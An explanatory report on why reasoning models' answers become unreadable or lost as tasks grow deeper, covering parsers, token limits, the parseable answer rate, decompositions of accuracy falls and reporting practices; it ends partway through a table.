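# Loss of readable answers in reasoning models as tasks get longer

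## How a reasoning model's answer reaches the score

A language model is a computer program that calculates which words are likely to come next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. Researchers call that intermediate text the chain of thought, the reasoning trace or "thinking". In this report, the term for it is *working*.

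Researchers usually test such a model on hundreds or thousands of problems with known solutions. Reading every output would be slow, so a program called a parser extracts the final answer from each one, and the test compares it with the solution. If the two differ, the model got the problem wrong. If the parser can't extract a valid answer, the answer is lost. This may happen because the model could not solve the problem, but also because it reached its length limit or left out a bracket. In some tests, lost answers become more common as the tasks get longer.

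### Tokens, working and the token limit

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are chunks such as a short word, part of a longer word, a few digits or a punctuation mark. To continue a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would fit next. The software around the model uses these scores to pick a token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. An output of 10,000 tokens therefore takes 10,000 runs, so longer outputs take more time and money.

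A few tokens are markers. One marks the end of the working, after which the answer begins, and another marks the end of the whole output. The model normally generates both in the same way as any other token, so the working ends only if the model generates the end-of-working marker.

Testers can force a model to end its working. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), a program counts the tokens in the working. When the count reaches a chosen budget, the program sets the score of every token except the end-of-working marker to minus infinity, so the model can only pick the marker. Without this kind of intervention, the model may never produce the marker. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) gave models up to 4,096 tokens per problem and found that a small share of outputs had no end-of-working marker, mostly because the model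 had started to repeat itself.

Whoever runs the model sets a limit on the number of tokens it can generate. The limit usually covers both the working and the answer, and the working comes first, so long working can leave too few tokens for the answer, or end the output before the answer begins. *The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is named after this effect. An output is truncated when it reaches the limit before the model has finished.

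According to OpenAI's guide for programmers, its reasoning models use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens for reasoning, depending on the problem. Users cannot see the raw reasoning, but it still counts towards the token limit. OpenAI suggests that newcomers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and the answer together.

### A running sum, from prompt to score

Take a small invented task. The prompt, meaning the text that the model receives, reads:

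> Start from 0. Add these numbers in order and write down the total after each one: 14, −6, 23, 8, −11, 5. Then give the final total between answer tags, like this: `<answer>7</answer>`.

The last sentence of the prompt sets the answer format, so the parser can search for a fixed pattern. Tags are a common format. Mathematics tests often ask for a boxed value instead, such as `\boxed{33}`, which uses a command from the typesetting language LaTeX to draw a frame around the result. When another program will use the output, the format is usually JSON, a notation for structured data with strict rules about braces, quotation marks and commas.

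In a successful run, the model's working reads 0 + 14 = 14, 14 − 6 = 8, 8 + 23 = 31, 31 + 8 = 39, 39 − 11 = 28 and 28 + 5 = 33. Each step needs one earlier value, the current total. This total is the state of the computation, the intermediate value that the model must carry correctly from one step to the next. After the working, the model writes the end-of-working marker, `<answer>33</answer>` and the end-of-output marker. The parser finds the opening and closing tags in the output and converts the text between them into the number 33. The solution is also 33, so the score is 1.

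Here are four ways in which the output might end:

| Output | How it ends | Parser extracts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 39 − 11 = 28, 28 + 5 = 33, `<answer>33</answer>` | 33 | 1 |
| Wrong but readable | 39 − 11 = 38, 38 + 5 = 43, `<answer>43</answer>` | 43 | 0 |
| Cut off | 31 + 8 = 39, 39 − 11 | nothing | 0 |
| Malformed | 39 − 11 = 28, 28 + 5 = 33, `<answer>33` | nothing | 0 |

Ordinary scoring gives the last three outputs the same zero, though they fail for different reasons. The wrong but readable output contains a subtraction error. The cut-off output contains no mistake but hit the token limit two steps from the end. The malformed output has the right total and lacks only the closing tag.

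Published tests use parsers much like this one. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, ask for the result between answer tags, score the first tagged answer, and mark an output without any valid tag as "NULL", which counts as not correct. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) asks models to put one of the labels "no", "low", "medium" and "high" in a box. Its parser checks the boxes from last to first, so that it doesn't take a tentative answer early in the working over the final one. If no box holds a valid label, the parser takes the last label word anywhere in the output. The output counts as invalid only if that fails too.

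Fallbacks of this kind change which outputs count as lost answers and which count as wrong ones. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) tries four forms in order: a number after four hash signs, a boxed number, a number after the words "the answer is", and the last standalone number in the text. On the running sum, the last-number rule would find the correct answer in the malformed output, which would now score 1. It would also take 11 from the cut-off output, where the model was still subtracting that number, and record it as a wrong answer. Neither output would then be recorded as a lost answer, even though the model is unchanged.

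Some testers exclude unreadable outputs from the accuracy figure instead of scoring them zero. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) did this after a hand check of 500 outputs showed that the parser had failed on 1.3%. For the four outputs in the table, accuracy would be 50% if unreadable outputs were excluded and 25% if they were scored zero.

### Task depth

The running sum has six steps, and each needs the total from the step before. Task depth is the number of dependent steps the model must carry out to reach the answer, so here it is six. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) builds a benchmark on nearly the same task. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. The model then receives a series of words, looks up each one, and adds its number to a running total. Task length in the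 paper is the number of these look-up-and-add steps.

Sinha and colleagues point out that a model could in theory learn to add all the numbers in a list in parallel rather than in order. They therefore ran a second version in which the model multiplies a chain of small matrices, which computer scientists generally believe can't be done in a fixed number of parallel stages. In another version, the words arrive one message at a time, which forces the model to go in order.

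A task's depth is separate from the length of its prompt. A question about one sentence in a long novel has a huge prompt and hardly any depth. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle can have great depth with a short prompt. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 moves for three disks and 1,023 for ten. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used the puzzle to test reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking*, and their prompt for ten disks is barely longer than their prompt for three. In the arithmetic tests of Panda and colleagues, however, the prompt spells out every step, so prompt length and depth grow together.

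Depth is also different from the difficulty of a single step. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) makes this point in reply to the Apple researchers who ran the Hanoi tests. Each Hanoi move follows from a simple rule. In Blocks World, another of the Apple puzzles, the player rearranges stacks of blocks, and the number of possible moves at each point grows with the square of the number of blocks. A short Blocks World plan can therefore be harder to find than a hundred Hanoi moves.

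Panda and colleagues vary the number of steps in a procedure separately from the look-back, which is how many steps earlier a needed value may be. Each step is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The running sum always has a look-back of one. A line such as "S7 = S6 − S4" also needs a value from three steps before, which makes that step harder without adding steps to the task.

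Greater depth makes both kinds of failure more likely. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, steps are independent, and it never corrects an error, it completes *t* steps without a mistake with probability *p*ᵗ. At *p* = 0.99, this probability is 94% for the six-step sum and 37% for a sum of a hundred numbers, and it drops below one half at 69 steps. This is only a rough guide, because accuracy on individual steps can also fall as the task goes on, as it did when Sinha and colleagues had models answer without any working.

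Each written step also uses tokens. Lawsen estimates about 10 tokens per Hanoi move, so a full list of moves takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, which is more than the 64,000 that Shojaee and colleagues allowed. Tasks with more steps therefore lead to more wrong answers and, under a fixed token limit, more lost ones. A falling score alone does not show how much of the drop comes from each.

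### Benchmarks and programs

Benchmarks usually report one percentage per model. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a typical scheme for a current index, in which an attempt at most tests scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The output limit is 16,384 tokens for non-reasoning models and the maximum the developer allows for reasoning models. Allowing reasoning models this much output should reduce truncation, but it does not prevent malformed answers.

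With weaker models, a ranking can depend on which model finishes its answers more often. *ThinkBit* (2026) compared compressed versions of one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 500 competition mathematics problems. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens and no intervention, one version scored 39.0% and another 27.8%. When the testers cut off the reasoning at about 16,000 tokens and made the model answer immediately, the same two versions scored 41.0% and 41.4%, which suggests the original gap came mainly from finishing rather than mathematical ability.

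A program that runs a model can often detect a lost answer. A missing total can break the next calculation, but it can also trigger a second attempt. A wrong total of 43 looks like a right one, so the program uses it in the next calculation.

*Stop reasons and fallback*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, lists the codes that come with replies. One code means the model ended its reply by itself, and others mean the reply hit the token limit or filled the context window (the most text the model can handle at once). A truncated reply arrives as a successful response with no error message, so the program has to check the code. In the running sum, the code would identify the cut-off output but not the malformed one, which ended normally.

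The OpenAI guide warns of a similar case, in which the reasoning uses up the whole token limit and the customer pays for a reply with no visible text. *Silent empty generations from gpt-oss-120b, how I tracked it down*, a post on OpenAI's forum, seems to describe this problem. The model occasionally returned an empty reply and no error. Raising the token limit and lowering the reasoning effort together helped, though neither change would fix bad subtraction. The developer offered the exhausted limit only as a theory.

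Researchers disagree about whether answers go missing on deep tasks because of the model, the token budget or the test. Shojaee and colleagues attribute the failures to the model, because the first wrong move in their puzzles came long before any token limit. Nie and colleagues attribute them to the token budget, which the model's reasoning and its answer share. Lawsen attributes them to tests that give a zero both to a model that cannot solve a puzzle and to one that stops short of writing out the whole solution.

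## Counting lost answers apart from wrong answers

Testing these explanations starts with the parseable answer rate (PAR) and conditional accuracy. Panda and colleagues define PAR as the share of outputs that contain at least one extractable answer. Conditional accuracy is the share of correct answers among the readable outputs.

### One accuracy, two causes

Suppose a model produces *N* outputs, of which *R* are readable and *K* are correct. As long as unreadable outputs score zero,

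accuracy = K/N = (R/N) × (K/R) = PAR × conditional accuracy.

Here are invented counts for two models with the same accuracy:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Readable | 960 | 640 |
| Correct | 600 | 600 |
| PAR | 96% | 64% |
| Conditional accuracy | 62.5% | 93.75% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |

Model X has 360 wrong answers and 40 lost ones, while Model Y has 40 wrong answers and 360 lost ones. A larger token limit might help Y a great deal but do almost nothing for X.

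Real models differ in this way too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on CogniLoad, a benchmark where the model follows a series of updates about several people and then answers a question about one of them. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 76% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 75%. Gemini was usually right when it finished, but it often ran into the limit of 32,768 tokens for prompt and output together. It averaged 14,416 tokens per problem, against 6,232 for o4-mini. Kaiser and colleagues measure the share of outputs that finish within the limit instead of PAR, so they count a finished answer with a missing bracket as wrong.

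In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (Yang and Hou, 2026), three Qwen models with thinking mode off produced 450 outputs on competition mathematics problems under a limit of 2,048 tokens. The parser found an answer in 398 of them, and 49 of the 52 lost outputs had hit the limit. The automatic scorer accepted 373 answers. Accuracy was therefore 82.9%, the product of PAR (398/450, or 88.4%) and conditional accuracy (373/398, or 93.7%).

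A high PAR can come with more unnoticed errors. *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (2026) compares output formats for small models that turn customers' orders into structured data. Outputs in two of the formats almost always parsed, so nearly all their errors went unnoticed. On a small Qwen model, one of these formats gave readable but wrong results on 10.3% of orders. A wordier format failed to parse more often, but only 4.5% of its results were readable and wrong.

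### Splitting a fall in accuracy between two depths

Suppose a model has a PAR of 98% and a conditional accuracy of 90% on 10-step tasks, and 70% and 60% on 100-step tasks. Its accuracy falls from 88.2% to 42.0%, or by 46.2 points. To divide this fall between lost and wrong answers, multiply the change in each factor by the average of the other. With *P* for PAR and *Q* for conditional accuracy, this midpoint rule is

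A₁ − A₂ = (P₁ − P₂) × (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 + (Q₁ − Q₂) × (P₁ + P₂)/2.

The full sum is:

- Lost answers: (0.98 − 0.70) × (0.90 + 0.60)/2 = 0.28 × 0.75 = 0.210
- Wrong answers: (0.90 − 0.60) × (0.98 + 0.70)/2 = 0.30 × 0.84 = 0.252
- Total: 0.210 + 0.252 = 0.462

Lost answers account for 21.0 points of the fall and wrong answers for 25.2.

The rule comes from demography. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) traces the simple averages to a 1955 paper by the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa. *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* (Das Gupta, 1993), a manual for the US Census Bureau, applies the rule to men's earnings in 1980. White men averaged $5,857 more than Black men, counting those who earned nothing. Under the rule, $4,370 of the gap comes from white men's higher earnings among those who earned, and $1,487 comes from the larger share of white men who earned anything.

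Using averages as weights makes the parts add up to the whole fall. Using the 10-step values instead would give parts of 25.2 and 29.4 points, a total that is 8.4 points too high. The 100-step values would give 16.8 and 21.0, a total that is 8.4 points too low. Das Gupta also sees no reason to prefer either population as the standard. Kaiser and colleagues use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum and need no weights. On these numbers, their method attributes 45.4% of the fall to lost answers, compared with 45.5% under the midpoint rule.

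A plain count gives a different split. Lost outputs rise from 2% to 30% of the total (28 points), and readable wrong answers rise from 9.8% to 28% (18.2 points). These increases also add up to 46.2 points. The midpoint rule attributes less of the drop to lost answers because some of them would have been wrong anyway. It multiplies the 28 points by 75%, the average accuracy of readable answers at the two depths.

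Neither split identifies a cause. Das Gupta warns that the effects in such a sum need not be causal. For example, a model might make an error at step 12, get totals that don't make sense, and keep checking them until it hits the token limit. The sum would count this output as a lost answer, even though the error led to the loss.

### When the hardest problems are the ones lost

Conditional accuracy covers only the readable answers, which may come mostly from easy problems. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 problems are easy and 400 are hard, and that a model would get 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right if it delivered every answer. Its accuracy would then be 66%. If it lost the answers to 300 randomly chosen hard problems, it would deliver 700 readable answers, of which 540 + 30 = 570 would be correct, and its conditional accuracy would be 81.4%. If it lost the answers to all 400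 hard problems, conditional accuracy would reach 90%, although the model's ability had not changed.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of selection is common. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, gave 2,787 competition problems to ten model configurations, ten times each, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. They estimated how likely an unfinished output was to finish correctly or incorrectly at each length. For every configuration, the rate of correct finishes rose early and then declined. The rate of incorrect finishes eventually overtook it for the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models and one Gemma model, but never did for several stronger models. Kaiser and colleagues found that, among finished outputs, incorrect ones averaged 1.23 times the length of correct ones. Outputs that hit a limit are therefore probably worse than average, though how much worse depends on the model.

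It is possible to put bounds on the damage without knowing which problems were lost. Let *A* be the measured accuracy and *u* the unknown share of lost outputs that would have been correct. If the model had delivered every answer, and its readable answers had stayed the same, accuracy would have been

A + (1 − PAR) × u.

Since *u* is between 0 and 1, this figure is between *A* and *A* + (1 − PAR). In the example with 300 lost answers, the range is 57% to 87%, which includes the true value of 66%. Conditional accuracy is also in the range, and equals the true value if the lost outputs would have been right as often as the readable ones. If the lost problems are harder than the rest, the true value is below conditional accuracy, and the range narrows to 57% to 81.4%.

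The bounds also give the smallest possible fall in accuracy between two depths. If all its answers had been readable, the model in the midpoint sum would have scored between 88.2% and 90.2% at 10 steps, and between 42% and 72% at 100 steps. Its accuracy would therefore have fallen by at least 16.2 points, even if every lost answer was wrong at 10 steps and right at 100.

When few answers are lost, the method of counting them hardly affects accuracy. The 1.3% loss in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* can change accuracy by at most 1.3 points. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports a somewhat larger loss. On a multiple-choice science test, a small Gemma-3 model sometimes gave a computed value instead of a letter, and only 92.87% of its outputs were usable. Its accuracy was 35.9% over all outputs and 38.6% over the usable ones, and would have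 been 43.0% if every unusable output had been correct. The paper compares a model's accuracy with and without thinking only where the two conditions produce answers at similar rates.

A larger token limit can show what some of the lost answers would have been. Yang and Hou found that two DeepSeek models lost five of 300 outputs to the 2,048-token limit. When the limit was raised to 8,192 tokens, the automatic scorer marked three of the five correct and two wrong. That is 60% correct, compared with 77% for the outputs that were readable at the lower limit, but five outputs are far too few to establish a difference.

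### A chance of error and a chance of loss at every step

Medical statisticians use competing-risks models when patients face several possible events and one event can prevent another. These models use the hazard, the chance of an event at a given moment among patients still at risk. *Competing risks and the clinical community* defines the hazard for two competing events, each of which removes the patient from the group at risk.

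Losing the output ends a run in the same way, but an error does not. A model that has added wrongly goes on writing, and it can still lose the output later. So suppose that at each step the output is lost with probability *h*, and that a surviving output whose state is still correct picks up an error with probability *e*. The model never repairs an error, a wrong total never turns out right by luck, and errors do not affect *h*. After *t* steps,

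- PAR = (1 − h)ᵗ
- conditional accuracy = (1 − e)ᵗ
- accuracy = (1 − h)ᵗ × (1 − e)ᵗ

With *e* at 1% and *h* at 0.5%, these formulas give:

| Steps | PAR | Conditional accuracy | Correct | Wrong but readable | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95.1% | 90.4% | 86.0% | 9.1% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 77.8% | 60.5% | 47.1% | 30.7% | 22.2% |
| 100 | 60.6% | 36.6% | 22.2% | 38.4% | 39.4% |
| 200 | 36.7% | 13.4% | 4.9% | 31.8% | 63.3% |

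Wrong answers become rarer after about 110 steps because the model loses so many of the outputs that contain errors, even though it is as error-prone as before. Lost answers rise from 35% of all failures at 10 steps to 67% at 200, while both chances stay constant. Panda and colleagues found that this share rose from 28.8% to 43.1% between 5 and 95 steps, but that rise alone therefore doesn't show that *h* grows with depth.

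PAR itself is a better guide. If *h* is constant, every additional 50 steps destroys the same fraction of the remaining outputs, and the logarithm of PAR falls in a straight line. If *h* rises, the line bends downward. Compare the constant 0.5% with a chance that starts at 0.01% and grows by 0.01 points per step:

| Steps | PAR, constant *h* | PAR, rising *h* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95.1% | 99.5% |
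| 50 | 77.8% | 88.0% |
| 100 | 60.6% | 60.2% |
| 200 | 36.7% | 13.2% |

A study that measured only 100-step tasks could not tell these two apart. A fixed token limit produces an extreme version of the rising curve, with almost no losses until the working fills the limit and then very many within a few steps. Mistakes in the final formatting lower the whole curve without affecting *h* if they are equally common at every depth. For example, if a model forgets the closing tag 3% of the time, the curve starts from 97%.

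Differences between problems can hide how the hazard *h* changes during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that AI agents have a constant hazard, so that each agent has a half-life measured in the time a human would need for the task. Ord later concluded that the hazard declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that a comparison across tasks cannot establish this, because the tasks differ. Suppose that half of all problems carry no risk of loss and the other half carry a 2% risk per step. The model loses 32% of outputs in the first 50 steps but only 17% of the remainder in the next 50, because fewer of the remaining outputs come from risky problems, even though *h* is constant within each problem. A mixture of constant hazards can never produce a rising one, so a rising *h* is harder to attribute to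 differences between problems, provided the mix of problems is the same at each depth.

If the data show the step at which each output failed, a regression can estimate the hazard directly. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for a different event, the first time an agent makes a claim that ends its episode. Its regression has a separate term for each step, so the hazard can vary freely from step to step. The same method would work for repetition loops, whose starting point is often visible in the text.

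The weakest assumption is that errors don't change *h*. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a model in which an error puts the run into a contaminated state, from which it may recover or fail. It also cites repeated agent runs in which one departure from the usual sequence of tool calls was associated with a 22.7-point increase in deviation at the next call. If errors make loss more likely in the same way, conditional accuracy overstates how often the model is right. For example, if *e* stays at 1% but *h* rises from 0.2% to 1% after an error, conditional accuracy at 100 steps is 47%, while only 37% of the answers would have been correct had the model delivered them all.

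In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) fit the curve (1 − e)ᵗ to five older models on tasks of 5 to 50 steps. The curve explained more than 90% of the variation in accuracy on two of the three tasks. Their estimates of *e* treat malformed answers, truncated outputs and service errors as missing data, which is safe only if whether an answer is lost is unrelated to whether it would have been wrong. Malformed answers did not exceed 5.5% for any model on any task, so this source of missing data was small.

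### How many outputs a study needs

Small changes in PAR are hard to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 98% to 95%, at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula for two proportions gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.05) / 0.03² ≈ 585

outputs at each depth. A 90% chance takes about 780.

If 588 of 600 outputs are readable at one depth, the PAR is 98%, with a 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) of 96.5% to 98.9%. If 570 of 600 are readable at another depth, the PAR is 95%, with an interval of 93.0% to 96.5%. The interval for the 3-point fall is 0.9 to 5.1 points. With only 100 outputs at each depth, the same two rates would be compatible with anything from a fall of 8.1 points to a rise of 2.1 points. Chapra and colleagues ran 40 trials for each model and depth on each task, so their accuracy figures are uncertain by 12 to 16 points either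 way.

These figures assume independent outputs, one per problem. Outputs on the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. With ten outputs per problem and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the study needs 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as many outputs, or about 2,165 at each depth. Adding new problems is therefore usually more useful than repeating old ones. Yang and Hou account for this correlation by resampling whole questions, along with every model's output on them, when they calculate their intervals.

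### What to report at each depth

Kaiser and colleagues ask researchers to report at least the completion rate and conditional accuracy alongside accuracy and output length. Yang and Hou also want the reason each output ended, and they finalize these records before anyone judges correctness. A study of task depth should also count each way of losing an answer separately, because a higher token limit does not fix a missing bracket.

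Putting every output into exactly one category takes a few rules. An output that gives a readable answer before hitting the token limit counts as correct or wrong, as with one of Yang and Hou's 450 Qwen outputs. Repetition loops usually hit the limit too, so the test for repetition has to come before the test for truncation. The service's stop code is also needed, because an output can break off during the working without running out of tokens. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) examines a version of Olmo-3-7B after further training. On chemistry questions, 41.8% of the model's outputs broke off during the working, nearly all of them at the limit. On grade-school mathematics, most of the outputs that broke off had stopped before reaching it.

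Service errors give no information about the model, so testers should rerun those requests and report any that still fail, so that readers can leave them out of the total. The table below shows the minimum a study should report, with invented counts that match the midpoint sum. A study should also give the token limit next to the table.

| Outcome | How to recognize it | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
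| Correct | Readable answer that matches the solution | 882 | 420 |
| Wrong | Readable answer that does not match | 98 | 280 |
| Truncated | Hit the token limit with no readable answer and no loop | 5 | 170 |
| Looping | No readable answer, and the working repeats without progress | 3 | 90 |
| Malformed | Ended by itself, with an answer or working in broken form | 8 | 25 |
| No attempt | Ended by itself with an empty reply or a refusal | 2 | 12 |
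| Service error | The service failed before the output was complete | 2 | 3 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 1,000 |

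## Losses caused by the parser, the prompt or the scoring rule

Every count in that table depends on the test as well as the model. Some of the 25 malformed outputs at 100 steps might end with "Total: 33", which a person can read but a parser that searches for answer tags cannot extract. A prompt can also contain instructions for two incompatible formats, a service can return an empty reply, and a tester can set a token limit too low for the model to finish its working. All of these cause lost answers that have little to do with the model's ability to do the task.

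### Strict and lenient extraction

A strict parser accepts an answer only in the exact form the prompt asked for. In *LeanReviewBench* (2026), models review mathematics written for the proof checker Lean and reply with the single word "aligned" or "misaligned". The parser ignores capitals and surrounding spaces, but it rejects an answer with a full stop after the word. A second version of the test asks for JSON, and its parser does not repair malformed objects or infer the label from the model's explanation. Chapra and colleagues also use a strict parser.

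A lenient parser searches the whole output for something that looks like an answer. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, scored the same outputs with a strict parser and a lenient one. On 238 grade-school problems from GSM8K, the strict parser found no answer in 96% to 98% of the outputs of Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model, depending on the prompt. Strict accuracy was between 0.8% and 4.2%, and lenient accuracy was between 44.5% and 50.8%. They use lenient accuracy only for diagnosis and attribute the gap mainly to missing final answers and format problems. The 512-token limit probably contributed, since the outputs averaged about 2,000 characters, or roughly 500 tokens of English.

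The same model had a different problem on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The strict parser extracted an answer from every output, so PAR was 100%, but strict accuracy was 28% to 30%, against 46% to 85% for the lenient parser. The strict parser must often have picked up a letter other than the model's answer. These outputs count as wrong rather than lost, so a perfect PAR doesn't rule out a faulty parser.

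A very low loss rate can also come from a parser that accepts almost any output. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* reports that under 0.1% of GSM8K outputs were unreadable, but its parser takes the last number in the output, so it nearly always extracts something. On MATH, a harder benchmark, most extraction failures occurred because the final box was missing, rather than because the parser had trouble reading the mathematics.

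### Two extractors on the same outputs

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring methods on outputs from 36 open models across 15 tasks. Each model was prompted to end with "Final answer:" followed by its answer. One method searched for that pattern and compared the extracted answer with the solution. Other methods gave the question, the output and the solution to a second model, which judged whether the output was correct. The reference labels came from a larger model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, which agreed with human readers on 97.5% of 3,212 judgments.

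The table shows how often each method disagreed with the reference labels, averaged over the models:

| Benchmark | Pattern matching | Qwen3-0.6B as judge | Qwen3-14B as judge | Small trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 5.6% | 28.8% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 26.7% | 41.3% | 6.4% | 6.3% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 11.9% | 49.8% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| CoQA (answers from a passage) | 33.0% | 24.8% | 19.1% | 11.8% |

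A model judge is therefore no improvement if the model is too weak. The trained judge has an advantage here because it learned from labels by the same Nemotron model.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also separate failures to find an answer from failures to match it with the solution. On the mathematics tasks, pattern matching found no answer in over 60% of Llama-3 70B's outputs. This lowered the model's accuracy by 29.0 points, so somewhat under half of those outputs were correct. About 20% of Qwen3-32B's outputs were unreadable, but this lowered its accuracy by only 2.6 points, so about one in eight of them was correct. These fractions are the unknown *u* in the bounds on accuracy, and they differ so much between models that testers should not use a value from another study.

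Pattern matching almost always found an answer in Gemma-3 27B's output on passage-based tasks, but the model still lost 28.7 points. Its answers were often wordier than the reference answers, and the comparison rule rejected them.

### First answers, last answers and repairs

Suppose a model working on the running sum writes `<answer>43</answer>`, checks its work, and then writes `<answer>33</answer>`. A parser that takes the first answer scores this output as wrong, and one that takes the last scores it as correct. Taking the last answer fails if the model finishes properly and then repeats the example from the prompt, `<answer>7</answer>`.

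A last-answer rule is riskier without tags. The standard evaluation code for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, can fall back on taking the last standalone capital letter from A to J as the answer. If an output breaks off after "Next I", the code extracts the pronoun as option I. *ABCD* (2026) replaces this rule with a search for the full text of an option.

Some parsers also repair broken answers. Adding the missing closing tag to `<answer>33` recovers the correct total, 33. But if the token limit cut the output off after the first digit, the same repair turns `<answer>3` into a wrong answer of 3. Testers who repair outputs should report how many they repaired.

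### A parser bug and a token limit in STEMGym

Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *STEMGYM*, had a parser bug and a low token limit at the same time. Their benchmark simulates an electron microscope. In one part of it, commercial models look at small image tiles and report any defects as JSON. A reply might read:

`{"n_atoms": 150, "defects": [{"row": 20, "col": 31, "type": "vacancy"}], "phase": 0}`

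GPT-5 mini failed on nearly every tile, even with three attempts. Many of its replies were empty, and others looked cut off by the 1,024-token limit. Some of the replies that looked cut off were complete, but the extraction code had started at the inner brace, the one before "row", and left out the beginning of the object. The result wasn't valid JSON, so the parser recorded a failure.

Polat and colleagues rewrote the parser to match each opening brace with its closing brace and return the outermost complete object. They then reran 30 combinations of task, simulated specimen and scanning strategy. The failure rate stayed near 100% because most of the replies were empty or cut off. One reply contained a value for every field and lacked only the last brace.

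The fault in the parser explained little of the loss. GPT-5 mini reasons before it answers, and that reasoning used up the token limit. Retries didn't help because each one had the same limit. OpenAI's suggested reserve of 25,000 tokens is about 24 times that limit. Under the same limit, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Scout lost no answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost three in about 7,500 calls. Polat and colleagues left GPT-5 mini out of their main comparison and did not test a higher limit, so the result shows almost nothing about how well it can find defects.

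### Prompts and limits chosen by the tester

Manik and Wang also measured the effect of conflicting instructions. Their chain-of-thought prompt for ARC-Challenge still told models to output only the answer. A revised prompt allowed up to four short reasoning steps and required the letter on a separate final line. Averaged over four models and 500 questions, accuracy rose from 57.9% to 89.3%. The share of missing answers also rose, from 3.3% to 7.4%, so a tester who looked only at PAR would have chosen the worse prompt. On the same outputs, a second parser gave accuracies of 72.9% and 92.0%, a gain of 19.1 points instead of 31.4. This suggests that more than a third of the original gain came from how answers were extracted. Ambiguous wording, as in Panda and colleagues' arithmetic prompt, is harder to spot than an outright conflict.

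In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested how prompt format and token limits affect small reasoning models on competition mathematics. The models did best with a mathematics instruction inside their chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Removing the template reduced accuracy, especially for models trained to follow instructions. Lowering the token limit also reduced accuracy, by amounts that varied between models and benchmarks.

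They recommend a parser that recognizes equivalent expressions instead of comparing exact text, but they did not test extraction by itself. In their closest test, they ran two models in two evaluation frameworks, which can differ in prompt template, extraction method and the software that runs the model. On a 30-problem competition, one model scored 26.6% in both frameworks, while S1.1-7B scored 22.2% in one and 17.7% in the other. With three runs per problem, that gap is about four answers out of 90.

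Hochlehnert and colleagues, like Kaiser and colleagues, found that wrong outputs tend to be longer than correct ones. Outputs close to the 32,768-token limit were almost always wrong. But truncation can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also held for complete outputs well below the limit and was especially clear above 10,000 tokens. Harder problems may cause both the length and the errors, since the comparison pools problems of different difficulty. Whether or not they do, a higher limit will probably recover fewer correct answers than a model's accuracy on short outputs would suggest.

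A score far below chance suggests that answers were lost because of the token limit or the parser. On a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions with a limit of 256 tokens, Manik and Wang measured scores of 0.4% to 0.8% for Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning. Always choosing option A would have scored 23.8%. Even a model that often chose the misconceptions would be unlikely to score this low, so most of Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning's answers were probably missing.

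### How the score treats a missing answer

Testers also have to decide what a lost answer is worth. Take the model from the midpoint sum, whose PAR falls from 98% to 70%. Its accuracy depends on the rule:

| Rule for lost answers | 10 steps | 100 steps | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 88.2% | 42.0% | 46.2 points |
| Guess among ten options | 88.4% | 45.0% | 43.4 points |
| Make up to three attempts, then count as wrong | 90.0% | 58.4% | 31.6 points |
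| Drop | 90.0% | 60.0% | 30.0 points |

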